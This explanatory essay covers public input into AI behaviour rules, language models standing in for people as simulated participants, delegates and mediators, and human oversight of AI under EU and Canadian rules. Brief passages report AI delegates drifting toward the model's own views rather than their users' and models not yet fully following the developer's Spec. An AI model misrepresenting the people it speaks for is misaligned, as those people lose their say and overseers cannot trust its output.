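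Theorists also test voting rules against axioms, which are exact statements of what a fair rule should do. One family, the proportionality axioms, would entitle a fifth of the voters to choose about 19 of the 95 ideas in the public constitution if they agreed among themselves. Huang and colleagues' formula could give them none, because an idea that the other group rejects gets a score near zero.

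The consensus formula seems the better choice for a single model that serves everyone, because proportional voting could put "always suggest seeing a doctor" and "never suggest seeing a doctor unless asked" into the same document. Proportional voting makes more sense if a company offers several versions of its defaults, which OpenAI mentions as a possibility.

Seeking consensus also leaves out whatever people disagree about, so the procedures used by Huang and colleagues and by OpenAI gave developers the least help with the most contested rules. Huang and colleagues found little polarisation and took this as a sign of common ground. But hardly anyone objects to a chatbot being respectful, and the researchers concede that people who share a principle may disagree about how to apply it. OpenAI's participants judged concrete answers, and their disagreements with the Spec were concentrated on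 politics, sex and conspiracy theories. OpenAI then worked mainly on preferences that participants shared.

Bachmann and colleagues also raise the problem of how much each group's preferences should count. People with high blood pressure might reasonably expect more influence over advice on blood-pressure drugs than people who will never take one. The paper suggests that a deliberative council, advised by experts, could set the weights, so that developers can't override the public with technical arguments. That helps, but somebody still has to choose the council. The paper offers a way to analyse such procedures but doesn't test any on real participants.

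### Does public input make the rules legitimate?

A rule is legitimate, in the sense that matters here, if people have good reason to accept it as properly made even when they would have preferred another. Huang and colleagues draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argued in 2020 that people with different moral views could accept principles that came out of a fair process. OpenAI, too, names greater legitimacy as a key goal of its exercise. For either procedure to make a behaviour policy legitimate, four things would have to be true:

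1. The participants can speak for the people whom the model affects.
2. They had a say on the questions that matter most.
3. The developer turned their answers into rules without changing what they meant.
4. The developer has to act on the result.

**Selection.** A thousand people are enough to estimate the opinions of US adults to within about three percentage points, so whom Huang and colleagues' sample represents matters more than its size. They couldn't balance it by race, because the survey company's tools didn't track race, and their filter removed people with no knowledge of generative AI. The dizzy patient might be one of those people, even though a model helps to write her medical advice. OpenAI reached more countries but only people who read English. Anthropic chose whom to invite to its dialogues, and a theologian has no mandate from other believers. None of the three exercises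 can claim to represent everyone whom a worldwide product affects, though Huang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs doesn't.

OpenAI selected every prompt in advance. Huang and colleagues let participants write their own statements, but only about how a chatbot should behave. Suresh and colleagues call the stakes of such exercises low because participants have little say over whether a company develops a model or what data it uses.

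Fischer uses cockpit doors to show how much depends on how a problem is framed. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators asked how to keep intruders out of cockpits, and airlines fitted doors that locked from the inside. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out and crashed the plane, killing all 150 people on board. The doors worked as designed, but the designers had assumed that any threat would come from outside. Similarly, a thousand people could give excellent answers about how a chatbot should talk to lonely teenagers without anyone asking whether it should talk to them.

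To translate the public's statements into rules, Huang and colleagues had several people merge them independently and settle differences by consensus, changing the wording as little as they could. They also published the data, so others can check their choices. OpenAI published its data too, but it inferred rules from rankings, which takes much more interpretation, and it didn't show participants the final proposals. It acknowledges that it may have misread what they intended. It could easily address this by sending each participant the proposed rule and asking whether it matches what they meant.

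The companies keep the final say. OpenAI promised to consider the results but not to adopt them, and Anthropic's later dialogues "might inform" its constitution. There is a reasonable case for this, since the company is responsible for the harm its model does and knows about risks that participants never saw. A majority could also vote for something dangerous or unfair to a minority, and even elected parliaments work within constitutional limits.

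But courts enforce those limits on parliaments, and a parliament can't set aside an election result because it finds the result impractical. A company that reviews the public's proposals, rejects some and revises the document again a year later is treating those proposals as advice. It could make a stronger commitment without giving up all control. For example, it could name in advance the rules that are open to change and promise to adopt participants' decisions on them unless an independent panel agrees that the risk is too great.

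The argument therefore fails, mostly because of the last condition, but it supports the weaker claim that public input improves on deciding in private, even though it doesn't transfer any authority from the company to the public. Staff who have heard from a thousand outsiders know more about what people want than staff who haven't, and published data lets critics compare the rules with what people said. OpenAI also told the public which proposals it accepted and which it didn't, while the patient in the hospital's workshop never received such an account.

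Even a fully legitimate policy would not guarantee that the model follows it. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI has admitted its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. A rule that the public wrote and the company adopted makes a difference to the dizzy patient only if the model follows it when it drafts her reply.

Asking the public is also slow. Huang and colleagues' participants voted on statements without discussing them, and both teams believe that more time for deliberation would produce better answers. Holding deliberations in many countries every time a policy is revised would take far more people and money than either exercise did, which is partly why the idea of having language models deliberate on people's behalf is appealing.

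## Language models that stand in for people

A language model can join a deliberation at any hour and at almost no cost, but it matters whose opinions it draws on. A simulated participant is a model that answers as an invented person, usually from a few facts such as age, sex and occupation. A delegate interviews a real person and speaks for them. A mediator drafts a joint statement from what real people have written, and those people can criticise the statement or vote it down.

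| | Source of the opinions | Who can correct them | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated participant | Training text and a short description | Nobody, since no such person exists | A model comments on draft replies as "a retired driver, 74" |
| Delegate | An interview with a real person | That person, if they check | A program interviews the dizzy patient and argues for her at a meeting |
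| Mediator | What people wrote themselves | Everyone who took part | A program turns 300 patients' comments into a proposal, and they vote on it |

### How a mediator finds common ground

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas, is a mediator for small groups. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose five patients are discussing whether the hospital should label replies that software helped to write.

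1. Each patient writes a paragraph with an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. One model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts from each patient's paragraph how that patient would rank the drafts.
4. The program combines the predicted rankings by a voting rule and shows the patients the winner, or several of the top drafts to rank for themselves.
5. The patients criticise the winning statement, and the program repeats the process with their criticisms.

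The third step is a small simulation of the patients, but they are there to overrule it.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports experiments with 5,734 participants, who generally preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators. The preference was modest, at 56% of cases according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, which adds that the two did not differ significantly in how well they included the minority's position. Groups disagreed less after a mediated discussion, but not after an unmediated one.

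These groups had at most five members, so participants could easily see whether a statement reflected what they had written. Nobody can readily check a summary of a thousand opinions. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) also warns that model-written summaries often underrepresent minority views. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing a thousand residents into a hundred groups of ten, finding common ground within each group, and merging the results in stages that people can inspect.

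*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's deeper objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. The five patients might all endorse "the hospital should be open about its use of AI" and still disagree about the label. They also never meet, and Tessler and colleagues accept that people who communicate only through a machine may not build the trust they need to carry out what they agreed.

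### Delegates on a public website

Mediation still takes people's time, because they have to read, write and come back. Delegates are meant to remove that demand. *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* tested "digital twins" of voters, using data from an experiment during Brazil's 2022 election. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), workshop participants trained an agent to act as their proxy in decisions about future medical care. Two in five could not name a person they trusted to be their proxy.

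Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, put delegates on a public website. Each delegate interviews its user and keeps notes. It periodically looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges its notes sufficient. It then writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the proposed group statements, and can propose one of its own. The user may not know that the discussion exists, but can edit or withdraw anything later, and gets a weekly email that highlights the contribution most likely to misrepresent them.

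Of 91 users whose delegates had submitted an opinion, only 8 ever revised one. The study doesn't show whether the others were satisfied or just didn't check. A delegate differs from a simulated participant in that its user can correct it, so a delegate that nobody checks is not very different from a simulated participant.

There is some evidence that the delegates were drifting towards the model's own views. Opinions they wrote from general notes had an average similarity of 0.745 to others in the same discussion (identical texts would score 1), compared with 0.649 when the delegate had interviewed its user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive. The comparison is at most suggestive, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews and people who complete an interview may differ from those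 who don't.

### The case against replacing participants

Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, reviewed sixteen papers and commercial products that proposed or tested models as replacements for human participants in research and AI development. Fourteen gave speed and scale as reasons, eight gave lower costs, and eight gave more diverse data. Six cited protecting people from harm, for instance by not asking them to provoke a chatbot into writing offensive text.

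Agnew and colleagues first list practical obstacles to using language models in place of people. Models generate false information, reflect public attitudes only as of their training, and represent minority opinions poorly. Text also can't easily replace measurements such as reaction times. The researchers concede that better models may overcome all these obstacles.

Their main argument is that replacing people with a model defeats three purposes of involving them, however good the model is. One is representation, which requires someone to put forward people's interests and respond when those interests change. Another is inclusion, which requires sharing power. A participant can withhold data, leave, object, or report the project to a regulator. A model that takes her place does none of this for her, and the developer gets the power she would have had.

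The third purpose is understanding. When a volunteer clicks "2" on a seven-point scale, the researcher takes this as a preference because she can imagine being in the volunteer's place. Agnew and colleagues imagine an alien that wanders into the laboratory and produces the same "2" by nudging the mouse. The researcher would have no grounds for adding that "2" to her data. A model trained on human writing is less foreign than the alien, but because it writes fluently, researchers are tempted to assume that its answers mean what a person's would.

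The argument against using language models to stand in for people has an empirical premise, that simulations get people wrong, and a moral one, that people have a right to a say in what affects them. A company could refute the first with a good enough simulation, but that would not affect the second.

### A Korean poll, with and without Koreans

In 2017, a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Organisers surveyed the panel before it received any information, after presentations and study materials, and after three days of discussion. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tried to reproduce this with six language models.

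For each model, they created 498 simulated citizens from the records of real respondents to the first survey, chosen to match the panel in initial opinion, sex and age. Each received a respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not the respondent's opinion. It answered the question, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, and debated in a group of six for three rounds. The table shows, for the real panel and three of the models, what share of those who chose a side favoured resuming construction.

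| | Before information | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% |

All six models ended with a majority for halting construction, while the real panel recommended resuming it. When asked directly, all six gave the panel's decision correctly. Disguising the plant under a fictional name moved none of them more than two points closer to the real result.

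Most of the changes of position in the debates didn't depend on the other agents, although an official reading the transcripts would have seen people citing one another's points and persuading each other. When Jang and colleagues hid the other agents' messages, so that each agent in effect talked to itself for three rounds, the final shares differed from those of the debates by at most nine percentage points. In another test, they gave agents an argument against their current position. Between 81% and 93% switched sides when the argument was labelled as their own earlier statement. Fewer switched when it was labelled as another participant's than when it had no label.

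The simulation was much simpler than the real event, which had expert presentations, moderators and questions over three days. That could explain some of the mismatch after discussion, but it can't explain the starting opinions, which ranged from 29% to 89% in favour before any reading or discussion.

Jang and colleagues also asked 640 simulated Koreans eight policy questions from national surveys. With GPT-6 Sol, the answers differed from the public's by an average of 31 percentage points. For example, nearly all the simulated citizens put flexible working ahead of higher parental-leave benefits, compared with 61% of real respondents. The simulated differences between groups, such as men and women, matched the direction of the real differences in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51. On three questions with a longer list of options, two simulated people of the same sex, age group,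 education and region picked the same pair of answers 46% to 47% of the time. Two real people did so 4% to 8% of the time.

Models do better at some other tasks. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) repeated an experiment in which people judged political headlines with or without an AI's credibility rating. Some models reproduced the direction of the human results, but others exaggerated or distorted the size of the effects. It is probably easier to predict how a credibility rating shifts people's average judgment than how a population divides over nuclear power.

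### What better models would change

Newer models haven't yet become much better at standing in for people. GPT-6 Sol was 31 points from the Korean public, and the far older GPT-4.1 mini was 30. More information about each person may help more than a stronger model. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) mentions agents that other researchers built from two-hour interviews with a thousand people, but building agents this way still requires asking people what they think.

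But if a future model predicted every patient's answers perfectly, the objection about accuracy would disappear. So would much of the objection about representation, since a model that tracked people's changing views could present them faithfully. The argument from understanding would also weaken, because researchers could point to a long record of correct predictions. The argument for including patients themselves would still hold. Similarly, a perfect opinion poll on the eve of an election wouldn't justify cancelling the vote, because citizens take part in the decision by voting, and their votes can remove a government as well as inform it.

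However, the moral premise applies to fewer cases than Agnew and colleagues suggest, because it protects only people who were entitled to a say in the first place. An annotator who applies a client's written instructions has no say of his own, so if a company switches to model-written feedback, his grievance is the loss of his wage. Similarly, nobody has a right to be consulted about whether a button is large enough.

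The empirical premise would partly apply even to a perfect model, because nobody could know the model was perfect without asking real people, and asking them again when circumstances changed.

Ordinary workshops also exclude nearly everyone. A dozen patients attend, and thousands who work nights or look after children don't. A defender of simulation could point this out, but inventing a night-shift worker gives no power to the real ones. Agnew and colleagues propose something that sounds much like a delegate. Participants would help set the agenda, supervise whatever stands in for them, and decide whether to give up their role at all.

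### Google DeepMind's experiment

In November 2026, a Google DeepMind team tested how people feel about having a language model stand in for them (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*). The team recruited US adults to match the population in age, gender, race and political affiliation, and analysed the responses of 746 participants. Participants divided a budget among four priorities in an area of AI policy. For privacy, the priorities were consent, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and letting people own their data and be paid for it.

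Everyone went through three processes in random order, each on a different topic, and afterwards rated their satisfaction with each from 1 to 10.

| Process | What the person did | How the budget came about | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Argued for their own view in a group chat | An AI "policy writer" revised a draft as the person and four AI agents debated | 7.6 |
| Delegate | Answered three questions from an agent | The agent spoke for them in a similar debate among AI agents | 6.9 |
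| Single AI | Answered three questions from the policy writer | The policy writer worked alone, using this interview and four with invented people | 6.1 |

Anthis and colleagues report that delegates closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion. This is based on a separate questionnaire, on which delegates scored 0.26 standardised units higher than the single AI and direct discussion scored 0.38 higher. On the ratings in the table, delegates closed 0.8 points of a 1.5-point gap, or about 53%. For perceived fairness, they closed 82% of the gap, and the remaining difference between delegates and direct discussion was not statistically significant.

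Participants generally agreed that their delegate had represented them accurately. This is weak evidence that it had, since some people in Fell's study of household-energy agents were just as confident about agents that disagreed with them. Participants' judgements of accuracy explained almost none of their preference for direct discussion. Someone could think the delegate had put her case correctly and still want to put it herself. The moral premise would lead us to expect this, although people may just enjoy chatting more than watching a chat. One participant said they "had no agency in the discussion", and another felt that the delegate "was steamrolled".

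The other four members of the "direct discussion" were AI agents playing invented people. So the 7.6 is a rating for taking part in a discussion with AI agents, and the 68% doesn't measure how much of the value of a meeting between people a delegate preserves. A meeting between people might have scored higher, because participants could persuade someone who would remember it the next day, or lower, because people interrupt and quarrel. Participants split evenly when asked to compare delegates with a discussion among humans, but none of them had taken part in such a discussion in the study, and no group of real people had to live with the budget.

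The experiment does support the more limited conclusion that if an organisation is going to let an AI write a policy after interviewing people, those people would rather have a delegate argue for them than leave the policy writer to reason alone.

### Longer messages, more influence

Before involving people, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 debates among delegates for simulated people, varying the instructions at random. They measured influence by how similar the final budget was to the one the represented person wanted. If someone wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settles on four equal shares, the similarity is 80 out of 100.

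Delegates had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less, or state the person's preferences in numbers. Speaking later in a round also increased their influence, but a more analytical style made no difference. Of the five models, Claude Opus 5 gained the most influence and Mistral Large the least.

In a repeat with only Google's Gemini models, every ten extra words per message brought the budget 0.36 points closer to what the person wanted, and every step down a ten-point scale of cooperativeness brought it 0.34 points closer. At those rates, going from 5 words to 100 would gain about 3.4 points, and going from the most to the least cooperative setting about 3.1. Having a delegate in the debate at all gained 6.2 points, judging by how much closer people were to their own group's budget than to other groups'. A person who knew which instructions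 to give could therefore gain more than half as much again.

Users may well ask for long-winded, stubborn delegates. In the study with real people, participants with less cooperative delegates liked being represented more, relative to speaking for themselves. If everyone used such delegates, the advantages might cancel out, but the researchers didn't test this. They suggest limiting each delegate's number of turns, which is also untested.

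### The hospital without its workshops

Suppose the hospital cancels its patient workshops and has a model play forty patients instead. The managers have a transcript by the afternoon, and it may contain some good ideas, including the label for AI-assisted messages, since patients in published focus groups have asked for one. Jang and colleagues think simulated debate is more promising for bringing out arguments for people to consider than for predicting opinion, though they had no way to measure how well it does this.

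But the forty simulated patients would probably resemble one another far more than forty real patients do, and the managers couldn't infer from them how many patients want the label. Simulated patients would also fail to reveal problems that no one has written about. In the Chinese pilot studies of a primary-care chatbot, the team learned about poor connections in the mountains because real consultations broke off. Simulated consultations wouldn't have shown this because they don't depend on a patient's connection.

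The workshop patient had little power, but he could come back and ask what had happened to his label, or complain to a newspaper. With simulated patients, managers choose who the patients are and can run the session again if they dislike the result, so they should call this testing rather than consultation.

Simulated patients would be useful a week before a real workshop. *UnexpectedParrots* uses them to pilot a study's questions and checks the model's reasoning for signs that different groups might understand a question differently. The hospital could find out that "Are you happy with AI replies?" is ambiguous and fix the wording before asking people.

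A delegate could help the dizzy patient if she is working on the evening of the workshop. It should interview her about the specific topic, and the hospital should set the same message length and tone for every delegate. Few of Habermolt's users corrected anything, so her delegate's contribution should count only after she has read and approved it. In Baum and Laux's terms, that would make her a gate instead of a switch. She might approve it unread, as the nurse might with a draft, but she would at least know that a delegate was representing her.

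If three hundred patients send comments, a mediator could draft a proposal for them to criticise and vote on. Staff should compare the draft with a random sample of the comments and with every comment from small groups whose needs differ, such as patients who can't read English. A request for a person to answer the phone might appear in only nine comments, all from people who find it hard to write, and a random sample could miss it.

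## What makes human oversight effective

Even if every reply has a label and offers a phone call, as the hospital's patients asked, somebody still has to notice when a draft leaves out the warning about fainting. The hospital relies on the nurse, who approves each reply, and the safety officer, who reads the logs. Both could stop bad advice, but they may fail to do so.

Baum and Laux treat oversight as a standard that a person has to meet. They define an overseer as someone systematically prepared and positioned to monitor a system consciously and intervene when necessary, so that the risks it creates are substantially reduced. A safety officer who is allowed to switch the system off but has never learned what a dangerous reply looks like does not meet this standard, and neither does a well-trained officer with no time to read the logs. Baum and Laux admit that "substantially" is hard to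 define precisely, because there is no agreed measure of "safe enough".

In their scheme, an overseer is always on the loop, since the system can produce its output without the overseer. So the nurse isn't an overseer just because every reply needs his approval. He is one only if he is also ready and able to spot a bad draft and stop it. He approves and oversees by reading the same text, so the two jobs look like one, but they can conflict.

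### Four conditions

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that an overseer must meet to be effective.

| Condition | What it means | The nurse | The safety officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | Can rewrite or discard a draft | Can change the prompt or stop the system |
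| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | Can see the whole record, not just the parts the software selected | Can see the replies and what happened to the patients |
| Self-control | She can decide on an action and carry it out | Is alert enough to read the sixtieth draft properly | Has protected time for the logs |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests | Cares more about a safe reply than an empty inbox | Will report faults in a project that her own manager championed |

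An overseer has no causal power if the stop button doesn't work or if everyone in the workplace ignores their decisions. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles may lose self-control, in this sense, because the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Fitting intentions matter because a racist who oversees a university's admissions software could meet the other three conditions and still use his position to mark down applicants of colour.

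How much of each an overseer needs depends on the job. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that staff can disregard the ranking and report problems. Sterz and colleagues also list factors that help or hinder oversight, and some do both. If the nurse has to explain every draft he rejects, he may read more carefully or approve doubtful drafts to avoid the paperwork. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops, suggests making the work more satisfying, since people who find their role meaningful are more likely to want to do it well.

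Sterz and colleagues also require the first three conditions for moral responsibility, and they sum up their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". On this view, if the hospital gave the nurse no way to discover an omission, he was neither an effective overseer of that reply nor morally responsible for the omission.

### From noticing a fault to correcting it

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by its results, meaning whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. They also describe what has to go right along the way. Suppose the dizzy patient takes a second drug that lowers blood pressure, and the draft ignores it. Five things have to be true before the nurse can put this right:

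1. **The information is available.** The second drug appears somewhere he can look.
2. **He detects it.** He notices one line in a list of fourteen medicines.
3. **He interprets it correctly.** He knows that the two drugs together make fainting more likely.
4. **He is able to act.** He has the authority, skill and willingness to change the advice.
5. **The action is feasible.** If she needs a phone call, his shift has ten minutes for it.

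Training helps mainly with the middle three. Another course after a missed error will not help a nurse whose screen hides the medication list or whose schedule leaves no time for calls.

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, someone such as a nurse corrects individual outputs before they do harm. In the systemic layer, someone such as a safety officer looks for patterns across many outputs and changes the system or how people use it. In the compliance layer, someone enforces legal and contractual duties, for example by using patients' reports to demand that the provider retrain the model. People in different layers have to communicate. In the paper's radiology example, a radiologist overrides a wrong reading of a scan, a clinical safety officer examines the wider pattern, and a committee restricts the software to certain groups of patients.

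They turned this framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, filling in the template revealed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The template can therefore expose a gap on paper, but nobody has yet measured whether organisations that use it prevent more harm. Baum co-wrote this framework and the paper by Sterz and colleagues, so their broad agreement with his work with Laux is not independent confirmation.

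### Meaningful human control

A different account comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where critics demanded "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The tracking condition is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The tracing condition is that its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

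A system could meet both conditions without anyone constantly watching or operating it, and a person operating it could still lack meaningful control. The hospital's system fails at tracking if staff agree that patients who might faint should get a call, but its drafts keep offering general reassurance and nobody's corrections change that. The nurse's edits fix only individual replies, so the officer is largely responsible for making the system itself respond to what staff have agreed.

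Tracing can fail even when everyone is competent. The engineer who built the record search knows that it sometimes misses medicines, but has never considered that she might have to answer for a patient's fall. The nurse knows he is answerable but believes the software reads the whole record. Tracing fails here because nobody has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility. The hospital could fix this by telling the nurse about the gap, or by making the officer responsible for it and teaching her how the search works.

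Baum and Laux regard this account as a complement to their own, which doesn't depend on any theory of moral responsibility. Its weak point for a hospital is the word "relevant", because managers have reasons to want quick replies, nurses have reasons to want cautious ones, and a system can't respond fully to both. Somebody has to decide whose reasons count before anyone can judge whether the system tracks them.

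### One person in two roles

The nurse's job as an operator is to keep the replies moving, but as an overseer he should hold them up whenever something looks wrong. If his manager counts replies per hour, every careful check makes his performance look worse. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who has to invite the best candidates to interview and also oversee the hiring software for fairness. If she can correct an unfair ranking only by inviting people who look weaker on paper, she can't do both jobs well.

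The nurse may also have learned from the drafts by now what counts as urgent, which makes their mistakes harder for him to see. A small hospital might also make him its safety officer. He would then audit replies he had approved himself, with the same blind spots and a personal reason not to find mistakes.

Baum and Laux accept that the operator is sometimes the only plausible overseer, and offer two remedies. The first is to put somebody independent in a higher layer, so that the officer doesn't report to the manager who sets the nurse's targets. The second is to design the software to reveal disagreement. For instance, the nurse could record how urgent a message is before he opens the draft, and the system could alert him if the draft treats it as less urgent. Sterz and colleagues note that making people think first seems to reduce the influence of the machine's suggestion, though people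 like such systems less. Neither remedy removes the conflict, and the second takes time from a nurse who may already have too little.

### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

European law first addressed human oversight through data protection. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use health data.

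A company could try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee sign whatever the computer produces. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a related problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA scored people's creditworthiness and lenders decided whether to grant the loans, so SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise, a rejected applicant could not have obtained an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have had to.

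A routine reply about dizziness probably isn't a decision of this kind. A score that determined which patients got an appointment this week might be, even if a nurse confirmed every booking, provided he almost always followed the score. The SCHUFA judgment concerned two separate organisations, so it doesn't settle how heavily staff may rely on a score produced and used within a single hospital.

Baum and Laux argue that a person who rubber-stamps decisions can satisfy the wording of Article 22, and that a well-prepared overseer may protect people better even if the decision doesn't require their involvement. Their reading of the text is fair, but European data protection authorities had already stated in guidelines adopted in 2018 that a token gesture doesn't count, and that the person involved needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

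### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act addresses the quality of oversight directly, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online text, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

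- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Deployers must also monitor the system, generally keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. One overseer may be enough for most high-risk systems. When software identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, Article 14 requires two people to confirm each match separately before anyone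 acts on it, although the law can exempt the police and border authorities.

Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in these rules. The powers to override and stop correspond to causal power and self-control, and the requirements about understanding correspond to epistemic access. Fitting intentions have no direct equivalent. They also note that Article 14 mentions the system's output but not its input. For the nurse, the danger is in the input, because a fluent, sensible draft gives no sign that the software never retrieved the second drug. A nurse who is aware of automation bias may also still be unable to resist it on the sixtieth draft.

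Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already in use before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. So a private hospital could start using a high-risk system shortly before the deadline and remain outside the rules for years, unless replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

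The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Europe's standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026. By that update, they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Spain's supervisory agency, AESIA, has written a guide to Article 14, but only a harmonised European standard creates a legal presumption that a system complies.

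The hospital's drafting tool may not be high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview includes robot-assisted surgery and software that scores exams among its examples of high-risk uses, but not drafting letters to patients. The 2026 amendments also clarify that software meant only to assist users or make a service more efficient has no "safety function", so it cannot be classed as high-risk on that ground. The tool could still be high-risk if it sorted emergency patients by urgency, or if its advice on drugs made it a medical device that needed outside certification. A hospital could therefore fall outside Article 14 even though its nurse had the same workload and was just as likely to miss a warning.

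Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, sorts systems into four levels by their likely impact. Systems at the lower two levels may decide without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two. In Baum and Laux's terms, Canada requires a gate for the most serious decisions, while the EU requires a switch and someone able to use it. An inspector can verify the Canadian requirement more easily, but a department can also meet it more easily by appointing someone who approves everything.

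### Green's objection and Elish's crumple zone

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and argues that they rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" (quoted by Wilson and colleagues) that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The policies let an agency use a flawed algorithm as long as a person checks it. If people can't check it effectively, the requirement offers no protection, and the agency has permission to use an algorithm it should have fixed or rejected. When harm follows, the agency can blame the person who was supposed to prevent it.

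Organisations often buy an AI system because they expect it to outperform their staff, then put the same staff in charge of catching its mistakes, an irony that Sterz and colleagues also note.

Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the nearest human operator in an automated system can take the blame for a failure, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. At the hospital, the nurse would take the blame. His name appears under the reply, and the log records that he clicked "approve", but it probably doesn't record that he had twenty seconds or who decided that this was enough.

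The conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues give the nurse a defence, whatever the log shows. They also allow several people to share responsibility, so a manager who knew about the pace and could have changed it may be responsible even though she never saw the message. This is a moral argument, and a court or professional regulator could disagree.

Green's argument is strongest against rules that require only a human check. It has less force against Articles 14 and 26, which also require preparation, authority and support. But those articles don't require anyone to show, before a system goes into use, that its overseers catch errors. Sterz and colleagues describe the evidence on how often people catch errors as mixed.

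### Proof before use and separate layers

Green proposes institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public or its representatives would then review the case before the agency could use the algorithm. Instead of relying on the nurse to catch every error, the hospital would first have to show that he can.

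The hospital could gather such evidence during a trial by planting errors in drafts and intercepting the replies before they reach patients. Suppose it removes an important warning from each of 200 drafts and the nurses catch 60 of the omissions, or 30%. If the hospital normally sends 2,000 replies a week and one draft in 200 lacks an important warning, the nurses will catch about three of the ten faulty drafts and send the other seven. Managers can then decide whether seven a week is acceptable, and whether better drafts or fewer messages per nurse would reduce the number at lower cost. The trial has to run at the normal pace, and the nurses must not be told which drafts are tests, because otherwise it will measure how well they read when they expect planted errors.

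A test like this can't determine how many missed warnings are acceptable, and patients who have fainted may disagree about that with patients who have waited a week for an answer. A low catch rate also doesn't prove that the hospital would be safer without the nurse. But the hospital can't count him as a safeguard against errors that the test has shown he misses.

Separate layers of review can catch some of what he misses if they don't fail for the same reason. If the safety officer sees only the parts of the record that the software selected, she will overlook the second drug just as he did. She needs another source of information, such as calls from patients or records of emergency visits in the days after a reply. The hospital also has to name a person responsible for each kind of fault, or it will repeat the problem from the hiring example, with each overseer relying on the other.

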